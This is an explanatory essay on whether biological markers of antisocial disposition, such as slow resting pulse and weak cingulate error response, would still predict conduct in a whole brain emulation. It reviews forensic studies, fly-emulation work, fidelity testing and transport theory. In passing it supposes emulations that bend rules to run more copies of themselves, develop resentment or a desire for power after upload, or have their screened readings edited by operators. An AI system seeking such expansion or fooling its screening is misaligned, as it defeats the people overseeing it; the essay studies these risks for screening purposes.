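# Would biological markers of antisocial disposition remain valid in an emulated mind?

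## The markers, and what emulation would change

Biological markers of antisocial disposition are bodily and brain measurements that differ, on average, between people who persistently harm or exploit others and people who do not. Researchers have looked for such markers for decades, and the best known is a slow resting heart rate. Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology in which software would reproduce the working of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the evidence on whether the markers would keep their meaning in an emulation is indirect and comes from studies of living people and early work on brain modelling.

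In a hypothetical case, a man agrees to let a laboratory scan his brain after his death and emulate it, which makes him the emulation's template. His medical file records a resting pulse well below average, and a brain scan during a reaction test showed weak activity in a region that normally responds to a person's own mistakes. Among living men, both findings are associated with somewhat more offending. The laboratory now wants to put the emulation in charge of other people's money, and a review board has to decide how much weight to give the two findings. The emulation has no heart and no blood flow for a scanner to detect, and it may run fast enough to experience a year in an afternoon.

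### What a marker predicts

A marker here is a measurable biological feature that is statistically associated with a disposition or with later conduct. An antisocial disposition is a lasting tendency to harm, deceive or exploit others. Nobody can observe a disposition directly, so researchers test markers against a criterion, an outcome they can count, such as rearrest within four years or a psychiatric diagnosis. The choice of criterion matters because rearrest, for example, depends on what the police do as well as on what the person does, and a swindler who is never caught is recorded as law-abiding.

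Predictive validity is how well a marker forecasts its criterion in a stated population and setting. Both must be stated because a relation that holds among released prisoners may fail among schoolteachers. Applying a relation learned in one group or setting to another is called transport, and going from living men to software would be a large step. A common measure of validity is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who offends scores higher on the predictor than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect predictor gives 1.

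Much of the research on markers does not test whether they predict offending. *Using physiological biomarkers in forensic psychiatry* (2025), a review of 431 studies of offenders with psychiatric disorders, classes 87.7 percent of them as cross-sectional, meaning that researchers measured people at one point in time and did not follow them afterward. About 77 percent of the studies looked for causes of offending, and very few tried to estimate who would offend again. About 85 percent concentrated on men.

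### The families of marker

Heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, both reflect bodily arousal. *Born this way?*, a review of research on psychopathy, describes a meta-analysis by Lorber (a statistical pooling of 95 studies) that linked low skin conductance, at rest and during tasks, to psychopathy. An emulation would have neither a heart nor sweat glands. If its engineers supply a simulated body, its pulse will be a number that somebody chose or that a body model computes from somebody's choices. If they supply no body, it will have no pulse. In a living person the brainstem slows the heart through the vagus nerve, and an emulation that included the brainstem would presumably still produce that outgoing signal, with or without a simulated body. *Increased cardiac vagal tone in childhood-only, adolescent-only, and persistently antisocial teenagers* (Raine, Brodrick and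 colleagues, 2024) reports a stronger vagal influence on the heart in antisocial boys, although earlier studies had pointed in both directions.

Measures of brain structure would fare better. *Age of gray matters* (2018) reports that brain measures helped predict which offenders would return to crime, perhaps more precisely than age in years did. *Neurobiological Correlates in Forensic Assessment*, another review, lists a 20 percent reduction of the temporal lobe in aggressive psychopaths. An emulation would have such markers almost by construction, since the scan records cells and their connections, and anyone with the data could compute a region's volume. However, these measurements would describe the template's brain at the moment of preservation, and they would describe the emulation less and less well as it learned and its connections changed.

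Just over half of the 431 forensic studies measured brain activity. The most common method was functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. An emulation has no blood, so it would not produce this signal, but its neural firing could be read directly. Direct readings would be better for many purposes, but the published results concern the blood-oxygen signal. To compare an emulation with those results, somebody would have to model how its firing would have looked in a scanner. An error in that model could make the emulation look more or less error-prone than its template was.

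Hormones such as testosterone and cortisol would exist only as settings. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists hormones, along with light and sound, among the signals that engineers would have to encode and feed into the emulated brain. A low cortisol level in an emulation would then be evidence of how its engineers had set it. The DNA sequence would play no part in the running software unless the model included the chemistry inside cells, and whatever the genes did to the growing brain would already be reflected in the wiring. The sequence would still be a record of the person whose brain was copied. Genetic data have another use in living people, as in *Resting heart rate and antisocial behaviour* (Karwatowska, Frach and colleagues, 2023), which used them to test whether a slow heart rate causes antisocial behaviour or merely accompanies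 it.

### How strong the markers are

Resting heart rate has the longest research record of these markers. Portnoy and Farrington pooled 114 studies and found an effect of d = −0.20, and Raine and colleagues report that result alongside a more recent pooled figure of −0.17. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread within a group. The antisocial people in these studies therefore had resting heart rates about a fifth of a standard deviation lower on average.

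A short calculation turns d into an AUC. Suppose heart rates follow a bell curve in both groups, with the same spread. Draw one person from each group and subtract one heart rate from the other. Over many such draws the difference has an average size of |d| and a spread of √2, in units of the standard deviation. The chance that the antisocial person has the slower pulse is therefore

AUC = Φ(|d| / √2),

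where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = −0.20 this gives Φ(0.141), or about 0.56. Shown a hundred such pairs, a judge who always picked the slower pulse would be right 56 times, against 50 for a coin. Or suppose the review board drew a line that caught the slowest tenth of people without antisocial tendencies. The same line would catch about 14 percent of those with them.

Some studies find larger effects. Raine and colleagues compared 139 antisocial boys in Pittsburgh with 145 controls and found an average effect of d = −0.41, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.61. They note that comparisons of separate groups tend to give larger effects than studies of the whole range of behaviour. A board assessing volunteers would see the whole range.

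The association is hardly in doubt. *Cardiac Autonomic Function and Psychological Characteristics of Heterosexual Female Perpetrators* describes a Swedish study that followed more than 700,000 men for 35 years, in which slower heart rates were associated with violent crime, nonviolent crime and accidental injury, but not with sexual offences. Because a slower heart rate predicts accidents as well as assaults, it may reflect a taste for risk or a weak response to danger more than a wish to harm. The result also does not extend to every heart measure. *Theories of arousal predict a link between heart rate variability* (2024), a meta-analysis of 48 effect estimates, found no correlation between beat-to-beat variability and aggression in response to provocation.

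The second entry in the template's file concerns the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that helps monitor errors. For *Neuroprediction of future rearrest* (2013), Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues scanned 96 male offenders before their release from two New Mexico prisons. During the scan, the men pressed a button when they saw the letter X and tried not to press it for the rarer letter K. The researchers then tracked arrests for up to four years. Police rearrested 60 percent of the men whose cingulate responded weakly to their own errors and 46 percent of those whose cingulate responded strongly.

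As a yes-or-no test, that split has an AUC of about 0.57, though this calculation ignores how soon each arrest came and how far each man was from the dividing line. Aharoni and colleagues' main result was stronger, with a hazard ratio of 0.51 after adjusting for age, psychopathy scores, drug and alcohol problems and errors on the task. This means that a man whose cingulate activity was one unit higher had about half the risk of rearrest at any given moment. Without the adjustment the ratio was 0.72, and a board that had only the template's scan would have to rely on that weaker figure. Only nine of the men were rearrested for violence, too few for a separate analysis. Aharoni and colleagues doubted that such markers could ever outperform existing risk assessments on their own, and left open whether anyone should use them to judge individuals. Allen later set out to validate and extend the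 result in *The Neuroprediction of Recidivism*.

Among living men, both markers shift the odds of an antisocial disposition only a little, so neither would justify much confidence about the template's disposition, even before he was emulated.

### What an emulation is, and where the work stands

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The same contrast applies to conduct, since a model trained on a man's honest letters may write honestly even if the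 man himself would have stolen a stranger's savings.

To emulate a brain, researchers first record how its neurons behave while the person is alive. After death, they preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image the slices and trace every neuron and synapse to produce a wiring diagram called a connectome. They then build a computer model from the connectome and fit it to the recordings. Finally, they give the model a real or simulated body and surroundings, so that it receives sensory input and its commands have effects. Mapping destroys the brain, so nobody could take another pulse reading or brain scan from the original person.

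Almost none of this has been done for humans. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field. Storing the images of an entire human brain would take more than two zettabytes (two billion terabytes). Engineers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but these were hardware tests that used simplified neurons and did not reproduce any real person's wiring. No team has recorded individual spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Most models also leave out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond. This matters for the markers because arousal depends heavily on that signalling, so a model could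 reproduce the wiring accurately and still lose what made one person calmer under threat than another.

Emulation of the fruit fly is much further along. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a small San Francisco company, announced that it had uploaded one. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) reports "91% behavior accuracy", a figure it does not define, for a virtual fly built from a wiring diagram, synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a very simple model of the neuron. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), the technical account published two days later, describes a model of about 140,000 neurons that exchanges signals with a simulated body every 15 milliseconds. The fly heads for food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust builds up, and eats.

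The same account describes several limitations. A handful of neurons represent the more than 1,000 that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. The team chose by hand how strongly each of them affects movement. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate walking flies, move the legs. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Eon Systems calls the result a platform for research and demonstration, and warns against treating it as proof that structure alone produces the full range of behaviour.

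In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced a more complete map, which shows the wiring of a male fly's whole brain and central nervous system and is the largest brain map so far. It covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and hobbyists soon had it playing video games. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of those whose code he could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement, and in some, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome was mainly responsible for the performance. More fundamentally, he notes that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the cells.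 The brain model behind the March fly fills this gap by giving every neuron identical properties.

Treating all neurons as the same can work in flies because, as Mineault notes, their brains are much alike and wiring drives most of what they do, while learning plays a far larger part in the mammalian cortex. Markers of disposition concern differences between people, so this method's success offers little evidence that emulation would preserve them.

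A second line of work, the "digital twin", is easy to confuse with emulation. Stanford announced the largest such effort in November 2026. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people over five years, and that doubts remain about whether this is feasible or useful. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out ten rounds of recording, using a powerful MRI scanner and sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. Meta had already released a model of this general kind in March, described in Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2*.

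A twin of this sort is a simulation by the definitions above. It learns which patterns of activity tend to follow which stimuli, and contains no copy of anyone's neurons. Trained on the template's scans, it might well reproduce his weak cingulate response, because that response was in the data. We could infer nothing about conduct from this, since the simulated response would play no part in any decision. It makes sense to ask whether the marker still predicts anything only in a detailed emulation, where the corresponding activity would help produce what the emulation does next.

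### Four changes

Even if the engineering succeeds and the review board has a faithful emulation, the emulation's circumstances would differ in four ways from those of the people in the studies.

An emulation could run at a different speed from a brain. At a thousand times the speed, it would live through four years, the period over which Aharoni and colleagues tracked arrests, in about a day and a half. A forecast of offending "within four years" would need to specify whether it meant calendar time or subjective time, which is time as the emulation experiences it.

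An emulation's operators could also copy it. They would have full state access, meaning they could read, save, restore and alter every variable of the running emulation. From one saved state they could start ten thousand emulations with the same template and the same file, so a mistaken judgment about one would be a mistake about all of them. Operators could also place a copy in a staged test, a constructed situation with a temptation in it, and watch what it does, an option no clinic has.

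A scan that stops at the neck would leave out bodily markers that researchers measured, such as the pulse, and may also leave out part of what shaped the template's conduct. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system in which local circuits distributed through the body coordinate behaviour together, contrary to the idea that control is centralised. This finding may not carry over to humans.

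An emulation would also face different incentives. The men in New Mexico returned to a society where police could arrest them and a felony would probably lead to prison. Nobody can jail an emulation in the ordinary sense, though an operator can pause it, delete it or restore it to an earlier state. It might benefit from making more copies of itself, or have authority over thousands of people it will never meet. No study of heart rate or cingulate activity has followed anyone under such conditions.

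## The view that markers carry over to a faithful emulation

A defender of the markers can accept all four changes and still maintain that the board would be dealing with the same man. If the emulation is faithful, whatever made the template honest or dishonest came across with his memories, and evidence about him is evidence about it. In its strongest form the argument has five steps:

1. What a person does in a given situation depends on the causal organisation of the brain, that is, on which states of which cells bring about which others.
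2. A faithful emulation preserves that organisation.
3. The emulation would therefore do what its template would have done in the same situation, so it has the template's dispositions, including any antisocial ones.
4. Among living people, a certain feature of the brain goes with antisocial conduct.
5. If emulation reproduces both the feature and the conduct of each person, it also reproduces the relation between them.

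The last step needs care because a correlation describes a population, not a single brain. Suppose engineers emulated all 96 of the prisoners whom Aharoni and colleagues scanned. Each emulation would keep its prisoner's cingulate response and tendency to reoffend, so the correlation across the 96 would survive. Emulating one volunteer, or a few hundred unusually talented people, would not guarantee the same correlation.

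### Who relies on the argument

The closest published version of this view comes from a philosopher and a psychiatrist, Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?* They argue that an emulation would be as prone to mental disorder as the human brain, because all mental functions are functions of the brain and an emulation by definition replicates the brain's functions. They focus on a healthy brain that might later fall ill. They set aside the template who already has a disorder because they think it obvious that his emulation "would inevitably exhibit dysfunction". Their definition of disorder covers disturbances of emotion and behaviour, so it would presumably include a severe antisocial disposition.

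Other writers assume the premises while arguing for a different conclusion. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon suggests that emulations may be a safer route to advanced AI than programs designed from scratch, because they are "relatively known quantities". The talk describes an emulation as a copy "so exact that it has your behaviors, your goals". But Salamon is comparing emulations with AI of unknown design, and an emulation could be far more familiar than such an AI and still differ from its template in the features that a marker detects. Salamon also warns that brains could quickly become inhuman once people start editing them, so the reassurance applies only to unedited emulations.

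In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) applies ordinary social science to a society of emulations, each with "the same mental habits and styles" as the person scanned. He expects older emulations to lie less and commit fewer crimes, as older people do. Yet an emulation can accumulate years of experience without its brain ageing. The results of *Age of gray matters* may suggest that part of the calming effect of age comes from physical changes in the brain. If so, an emulation whose engineers left out those changes might not calm down as people do with age.

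Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, come closest to addressing the board's problem. They worry that callous or sadistic people could gain control of powerful technology, and they point out that a clever person can lie in an interview or on a questionnaire. Measures based on brain scans or on EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, "might be particularly difficult to manipulate", though they expect such measures to require substantial scientific progress. They also think it "crucial to screen potential ems [emulations] for malevolence", especially the first people to be uploaded. Screening people before they are uploaded makes sense only if their dispositions carry over to the emulation.

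None of these writers tests whether a marker survives emulation, and nobody can until a human has been emulated. Althaus and Baumann say they have not investigated the brain measures in detail and recommend starting with a systematic review of the literature.

### Markers read before and after scanning

The board could use the pulse that a doctor recorded while the template was alive, or it could measure something in the running emulation. To use the recorded pulse, the board only has to accept that the emulation has the template's dispositions. The template's slow heart rate would then indicate the same things about the emulation's character as about his own, even if nothing in the software corresponded to a heart. Similarly, an old school report can still be evidence about a man long after he has left the school.

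How much of that evidence survives depends on how faithful the emulation is. Let r be the correlation between a marker and antisocial disposition among templates, and let f be the correlation between the templates' dispositions and those of their emulations. If the engineers' errors have nothing to do with the marker, then

correlation between marker and emulation's disposition = r × f.

A marker with r = 0.28 would be strong for this field, and it accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in disposition. With f = 0.8, the correlation falls to about 0.22 and the marker accounts for only 5 percent. Under these assumptions, emulation can weaken a marker taken from the template but cannot strengthen it. If pulse gave an AUC of 0.56 among living men, it would do no better for their emulations.

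A marker measured in the emulation must also mean what it meant in a person. For the cingulate response, the simulated neurons would have to respond to errors for the same reasons as the template's did, and somebody would have to express that response in the units of the published scans. The pulse may fail this condition completely. Krzanowski and Krzanowski list eight assumptions behind emulation, mostly from a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom, and the eighth is that an emulation need not reproduce all bodily functions. They take this to exclude the brain's regulation of the body, which would include its control of the heart. An emulation could therefore qualify as faithful while lacking the circuits that gave its template a slow pulse. The figure in his medical file would be as informative as before, but the board could learn nothing about him from a pulse generated for the emulation.

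Anatomical measures computed from the stored scan count as readings of the template.

Biological markers attracted Althaus and Baumann because they are hard to fake, but they become easier to fake after scanning. A living man cannot easily change how his cingulate responds to a mistake, but an operator can alter any variable in an emulation, including the ones the board inspects. A company that wanted its product approved could adjust the reading. A measurement made by an independent clinic before the scan may therefore be more useful than a more detailed one supplied by the operator. Having both would also help, because if the template's weak cingulate response did not appear in the emulation, the board would know that either the emulation or the conversion to scanner units had gone wrong.

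### What tests of fidelity might miss

Krzanowski and Krzanowski accept the premise of fidelity because it follows from the definition of an emulation. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on all its assumptions, and that builders may introduce flaws that amount to mental disorders in their own right. A board cannot rely on the definition of an emulation, because it must judge a particular piece of software and has only the makers' word that the software meets that definition.

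*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes a large battery of tests that engineers could use to check whether an emulation is faithful. Some would check the simulated network itself, for instance how often neurons fire and how closely their firing is correlated. Others come from psychology, such as finding a way through a maze, remembering which letter appeared several steps earlier in a sequence, sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning, retelling a story, and recalling events from one's own life. The aim is to match the original's results rather than to score well, so the emulation of a man with dyslexia should also have dyslexia, and by the same standard the emulation of a callous man should be callous.

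Most of these tests measure what somebody can do when asked, whereas a disposition shows in what somebody tends to do, for example after an insult or when money is left unguarded. The battery also includes tests of social understanding and helpful behaviour, which come closer, but somebody can understand other people without caring about them. Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, found that prisoners with more callous and manipulative traits reported less concern for others, but were no less inclined to take another person's point of view. An emulation might therefore pass a test of perspective-taking even if it had lost its template's concern for other people.

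Neuromodulation, the slow chemical signalling that most present models leave out, is a likely place for such an error because it affects mood and aggression. Linssen and Koene place it among the many mechanisms that engineers could include with more computing power, and they expect companies to sell emulations of varying quality at different prices. They also describe a common variant of the COMT gene that affects working memory. The gene encodes an enzyme that breaks down the neuromodulator dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, and a wiring diagram would not show how active that enzyme was in a particular man.

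Engineers without that information would probably fill in an average value. The emulation might then remember the template's first job, use his turns of phrase and sort the cards as he did, but get angry as quickly as an average person does. No experiment has shown this, but an emulation could plausibly pass tests of memory and speech while misrepresenting temperament in this way. Average values are especially harmful because they remove the differences between people that markers are meant to detect, which lowers f in the formula above.

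An error common to all emulations would bias forecasts of violence without changing how a marker ranks them. Suppose that leaving out a chemical that limits irritability made every emulation more irritable by the same amount. A marker taken from the templates would still rank the emulations in the right order, and f would stay close to 1, but a forecast based on human rates would underestimate how many of them would attack somebody.

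Linssen and Koene acknowledge that their battery of tests has limits. Some brain processes may affect behaviour in ways that nobody would notice without a specific test, and they call even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient". They warn that cheap emulations could be predisposed to mental disorders, including some that do not occur in nature. Research on human offenders could hardly supply a marker for a disorder that no human has had.

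Flaws in the simulation could also distort the measurements. A computer advances a simulated brain in small steps of time, and if the steps are too large, neurons fire in unison when real ones would not. The effect disappears as the steps get smaller. EEG is especially sensitive to cells that fire together, so a board that computed an EEG-style reading from such an emulation might attribute to the man a pattern caused by the step size.

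Linssen and Koene expect that leaving a biological body could shift someone's personality, desires and goals. If the emulation answers a personality test differently from its template, the board will have trouble telling an engineering error from the person's reaction to being uploaded. Linssen and Koene suggest testing immediately after the upload, before such a shift has gone far. That would help, although an early test may also miss resentment or a desire for power that shows only later.

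### Whether there is a brain signature to carry over

A perfect copy preserves a marker only if the original had it, and one group of researchers doubts that psychopathy has such a marker. Psychopathy is a pattern of callousness, deceit, impulsiveness and repeated offending. Researchers usually score it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a 20-item scale that assessors complete from an interview and official files. In *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, published in The MIT Press Reader, Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen concludes that no reliable evidence connects psychopathy with "brain abnormalities of any kind". If Larsen is right, the preservation argument may be valid but of no use to the board, because the emulation would have no marker to inherit.

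The most thorough support comes from *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (2024), a review by Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, including Larsen and Jarkko Jalava. It covers 101 MRI studies of adults and 1,573 tests of the middle part of the frontal lobes, which includes the anterior cingulate. In 85.4 percent of the tests, the researchers found no statistically significant relation to psychopathy. The significant results were widely scattered across this region.

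*Functional neural correlates of psychopathy* (Deming and Koenigs, 2020), an earlier paper by two of the review's contributors, reached a more hopeful conclusion. It pooled 25 studies of brain activity, all of which searched the whole brain, and found consistently reduced activity in part of the anterior cingulate. The later review added studies that tested regions chosen in advance, and much of the consistency disappeared.

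Larsen and colleagues also argue that review articles have hidden the field's null results. In Nautilus, Larsen reports that 64 percent of 791 effects counted from brain-imaging studies were null, but that null results made up, on average, only about 9 percent of the effects reported in 45 review articles published between 2000 and 2022. Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, traced the problem to how reviewers record results, and Jalava, Griffiths and Larsen (2023), in *How to keep unreproducible neuroimaging evidence out of court*, applied the criticism to court evidence. A review board that relied on the review articles would get much too favourable a picture of the evidence.

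Still, a null result in a small study is weak evidence that there is no difference. The psychopathy samples pooled in *Mapping the psychopathic brain*, a later analysis of the same kind of research, average about 23 psychopathic participants and 26 controls. Studies of that size would miss a real difference of d = 0.20, as large as the one for resting heart rate, about nine times out of ten, and a difference of 0.40 about seven times out of ten. If there were no difference, 95 percent of the tests should come out null. The 85.4 percent that Deming and colleagues counted is roughly what small real differences would produce, though selective publication of positive results could produce it too. They also found marginally fewer nulls in studies with more statistical power, which fits small real effects. Effects that small are still of little use to the board in judging one man.

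The criticism also does not apply equally to every marker. Cooperman (2026), in *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*, quotes Larsen as saying that skin conductance, heart rate and brain activity "tell a different story" from the supposedly shallow emotions of psychopaths, and wonders whether the tests are too simple to reveal a subtle difference. That dispute is about emotional reactions in people with a particular diagnosis, so it does not affect the large Swedish study of resting pulse and crime. The cingulate result from New Mexico is more vulnerable. Null findings on psychopathy do not refute it, because it concerned rearrest and held after adjustment for psychopathy scores. But it comes from a small sample, and small studies in this field have often disagreed.

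Researchers who do see reproducible differences have two main replies. *Mapping the psychopathic brain* accepts that the reported locations are scattered but proposes that they belong to one network. It uses scans of healthy people to find which regions tend to be active together with each reported location, then looks for overlap among those regions. This could explain why studies report different locations within the same network. However, some regions are connected to so much of the brain that scattered locations might lead back to them anyway. The map also shows only where group findings converge, so it does not give a score for an individual.

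Radecki and colleagues offer a more direct reply by testing prediction in 804 men. They fitted a statistical model to the brain scans of about four-fifths of the men and applied it to the rest. In these remaining men, the surface area of the cortex accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in callous and manipulative traits (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 13 percent), and cortical thickness accounted for about 6 percent. Neither measure predicted the part of the checklist that covers impulsiveness and criminal history. For a job handling other people's money, the callous and manipulative traits may be the more useful half to predict, since Althaus and Baumann suspect that callous people with good self-control are the most dangerous. However, the model predicted ratings by trained assessors, and the researchers did not follow the men to see what they did next.

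Studies also disagree about the direction of the difference. Earlier studies had mostly reported less grey matter in psychopathy, and Radecki and colleagues expected the same. They found more surface area, including in parts of the temporal lobe, where an older review had listed a reduction in volume. *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy* (2025), a study of 39 psychopathic men and matched controls, again found reductions. The men with the most impulsive and antisocial lifestyles had smaller volumes in several regions, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain Structure Differences Linked to Antisocial Traits in Psychopathy*. Some of those regions lie below the cortex, where Radecki and colleagues did not look, so both results could be correct. But a board that set its threshold from one study might reject volunteers who would pass a threshold set from the other.

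The larger study deserves more weight, and it supports a modest link between brain structure and callousness among male prisoners. However, the board could measure that study's marker, surface area, only from the template. An emulation would still produce brain activity, but the evidence for a signature in brain activity is weaker.

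## The view that markers fail outside the lives in which they were tested

A critic can accept that the engineers have copied the template perfectly and that his markers are real, and still tell the board to set the file aside. The argument for preservation holds that the emulation would do what its template would have done in the same situation. But an emulation that runs fast, manages strangers' money and has copies of itself at work elsewhere is in a situation that its template never faced.

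On this view, a marker is valid only for a particular population, setting and criterion. The AUC of 0.56 for resting pulse comes from people who lived with police, wages and neighbours who remembered them. Copying a brain preserves the marker, or at least the record of it, but not the population, setting or criterion. The population shrinks to people a company thought worth scanning. The setting may have no prisons or neighbours. The criterion also has to change, because police cannot arrest an emulation. The board would have to choose another outcome, such as unauthorised transfers of money, and nobody has tested any marker against that outcome in emulations.

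The association could even reverse. A slow pulse may be a sign of fearlessness, as its link with accidents suggests. A man who fears little will probably steal more than others when the deterrent is prison. But if emulations did most of their harm by obeying a crooked operator who threatened to delete them, a fearless emulation might do less harm than a timid one, because it would not give in to the threat. No experiment has shown this, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that an association keeps its direction when the incentives change.

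### What would justify transport

The standard theory of transport comes from two computer scientists, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*. They complain that researchers usually list "threats" to generalisation, which makes them look prudent, and seldom state the assumptions under which a result would carry over, which would invite attack. Their theory turns the critic's case, so far a list of threats, into conditions that a board could examine.

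In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and estimate a treatment's effect in each age group. They then want the average effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, they can weight the Los Angeles effect for each age group by that group's share of New York's population and add up the results.

The same method can fail in the second example, where the researchers have recorded language proficiency, which is correlated with age, but not age itself. If New Yorkers are no older but learn the language younger, the treatment works equally well in both cities and the results should not be reweighted. The Los Angeles average may be wrong for New Yorkers, however, if they are older. The proficiency figures look the same in either case, so the choice of method depends on knowing why the cities differ.

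Age would also become a proxy of this kind in an emulation. In people, years since birth, brain ageing and experience increase together, but in an emulation they could increase separately. A board that looked up the offending rate for fifty-year-old men with a slow pulse would have to decide which of the three to match.

Pearl and Bareinboim make such judgments explicit with a diagram. They draw an arrow from each cause to its effect, then add a square pointing at every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. Leaving out a square means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. If squares point at every variable, the populations share no known mechanism, and results from one are useless for the other. A companion paper, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013), describes the task as deciding "whether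 commonalities override differences".

The diagram limits what both the critic and the defender can claim. Faithful copying is a good reason to leave out the square that would point at the brain's own workings, so the critic cannot just say that everything about an emulation is unknown. The two sides still disagree about the emulation's circumstances and about which people the original studies followed.

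Most of the theory concerns the effects of treatments, but Pearl and Bareinboim note that the method also helps in carrying statistical findings from one observational study to another. For a marker, the corresponding formula is

P\*(Y | M) = Σz P(Y | M, z) P\*(z | M).

Here M is having the marker, Y is harmful conduct, z is a person's circumstances, and the star refers to the new population. The formula starts with the rate of harm that researchers found among people with the marker in each circumstance. It weights each rate by the share of their lives that emulations with the marker will spend in that circumstance, then adds up the results. Comparing this total with the same calculation for those without the marker shows how much difference the marker makes.

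The formula gives the right answer under two conditions. First, within each circumstance, the relation between marker and conduct must be the same for emulations as for the people in the study. Second, the researchers must have recorded every circumstance that matters and observed people both with and without the marker in each one.

Fidelity supports the first condition but does not guarantee it, because people who share a marker differ in other ways. In the New Mexico prison study, cingulate activity predicted rearrest more strongly after Aharoni and colleagues adjusted for traits such as age and drug problems. The unadjusted figure might well have been different in a group with a different mix of those traits, and a company recruiting templates would presumably avoid people with drug problems. The adjustments cover traits of the men themselves but not the job, household or neighbourhood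 each man went back to, which is the information z requires.

The first condition can also fail because people learn about the marker. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, once a trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug makers will rush to sell products that lower it, and the later population will differ from the one in the trial. Lowering cholesterol may still help if it contributes to the disease. Similarly, an operator who edited an emulation's cingulate response to satisfy a board would improve its conduct only if the response had helped cause that conduct.

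### A marker that points the wrong way

An example with invented numbers shows how much circumstances alone could matter. Circumstance A is ordinary life, with money to steal and police to fear. Circumstance B is work under an operator who threatens anyone who refuses a dishonest order. The first two rows of the table give the assumed rates of harm, and the other two are calculated with the formula.

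| | With the marker | Without the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in circumstance A | 10% | 5% |
| Harm in circumstance B | 2% | 4% |
| 90% of life in A, 10% in B | 9.2% | 4.9% |
| 10% of life in A, 90% in B | 2.8% | 4.1% |

The third row, for instance, comes from 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 and 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.9. People with the marker do harm at nearly twice the rate of people without it when life is spent mostly in A, but at a lower rate when it is spent mostly in B, though no brain has changed. The difference reverses when the share of life spent in A falls below two-sevenths, or about 29 percent. If half of all people have the marker, its AUC is about 0.58 in a life spent mostly in A and 0.45 in a life spent mostly in B, so a board that relied on the marker in the second case would do worse than chance.

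The original study would be unlikely to reveal this problem. If researchers followed 1,000 people with the marker and 1,000 without, all living mostly in circumstance A, they would expect about two harmful acts in circumstance B from the first group and four from the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. The New Mexico study had too few violent rearrests to analyse even as a single group, so it could not have usefully divided them by circumstance.

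A defender could rule out the reversal by assuming, for example, that a callous person is never less dangerous than a kind one, whatever the circumstances. Pearl and Bareinboim describe their results as a worst-case analysis, in which any variable may change the relation between any others, and say that someone willing to assume more can transport more. The defender's assumption is plausible for callousness but much less so for a slow pulse, since fearlessness can make somebody either a bolder thief or a braver whistleblower.

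### Circumstances nobody has lived in

The board could use the full table to correct for a change from A to B, but not for a change to a circumstance for which the table has no data. In circumstance C, for example, an emulation can win the right to run a thousand more copies of itself by bending a rule. No human has received that offer, so both entries for C are blank, and a larger study of living people could not fill them.

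Even a small amount of C does a lot of damage. Suppose an emulation spends a share c of its life in C and divides the rest between A and B as people in the study did, nine parts to one. The rate of harm in C could be anything from 0 to 100 percent in either group. The data guarantee that emulations with the marker do more harm only as long as

(1 − c) × 9.2 > (1 − c) × 4.9 + c × 100,

and this fails once c exceeds about 4 percent. The calculation allows for the extreme case in which everyone without the marker does harm in C and nobody with it does. If the board assumes that the rate in C is at most 10 percent in both groups, the limit rises to about 30 percent. But that is an assumption about a situation in which nobody has observed anyone.

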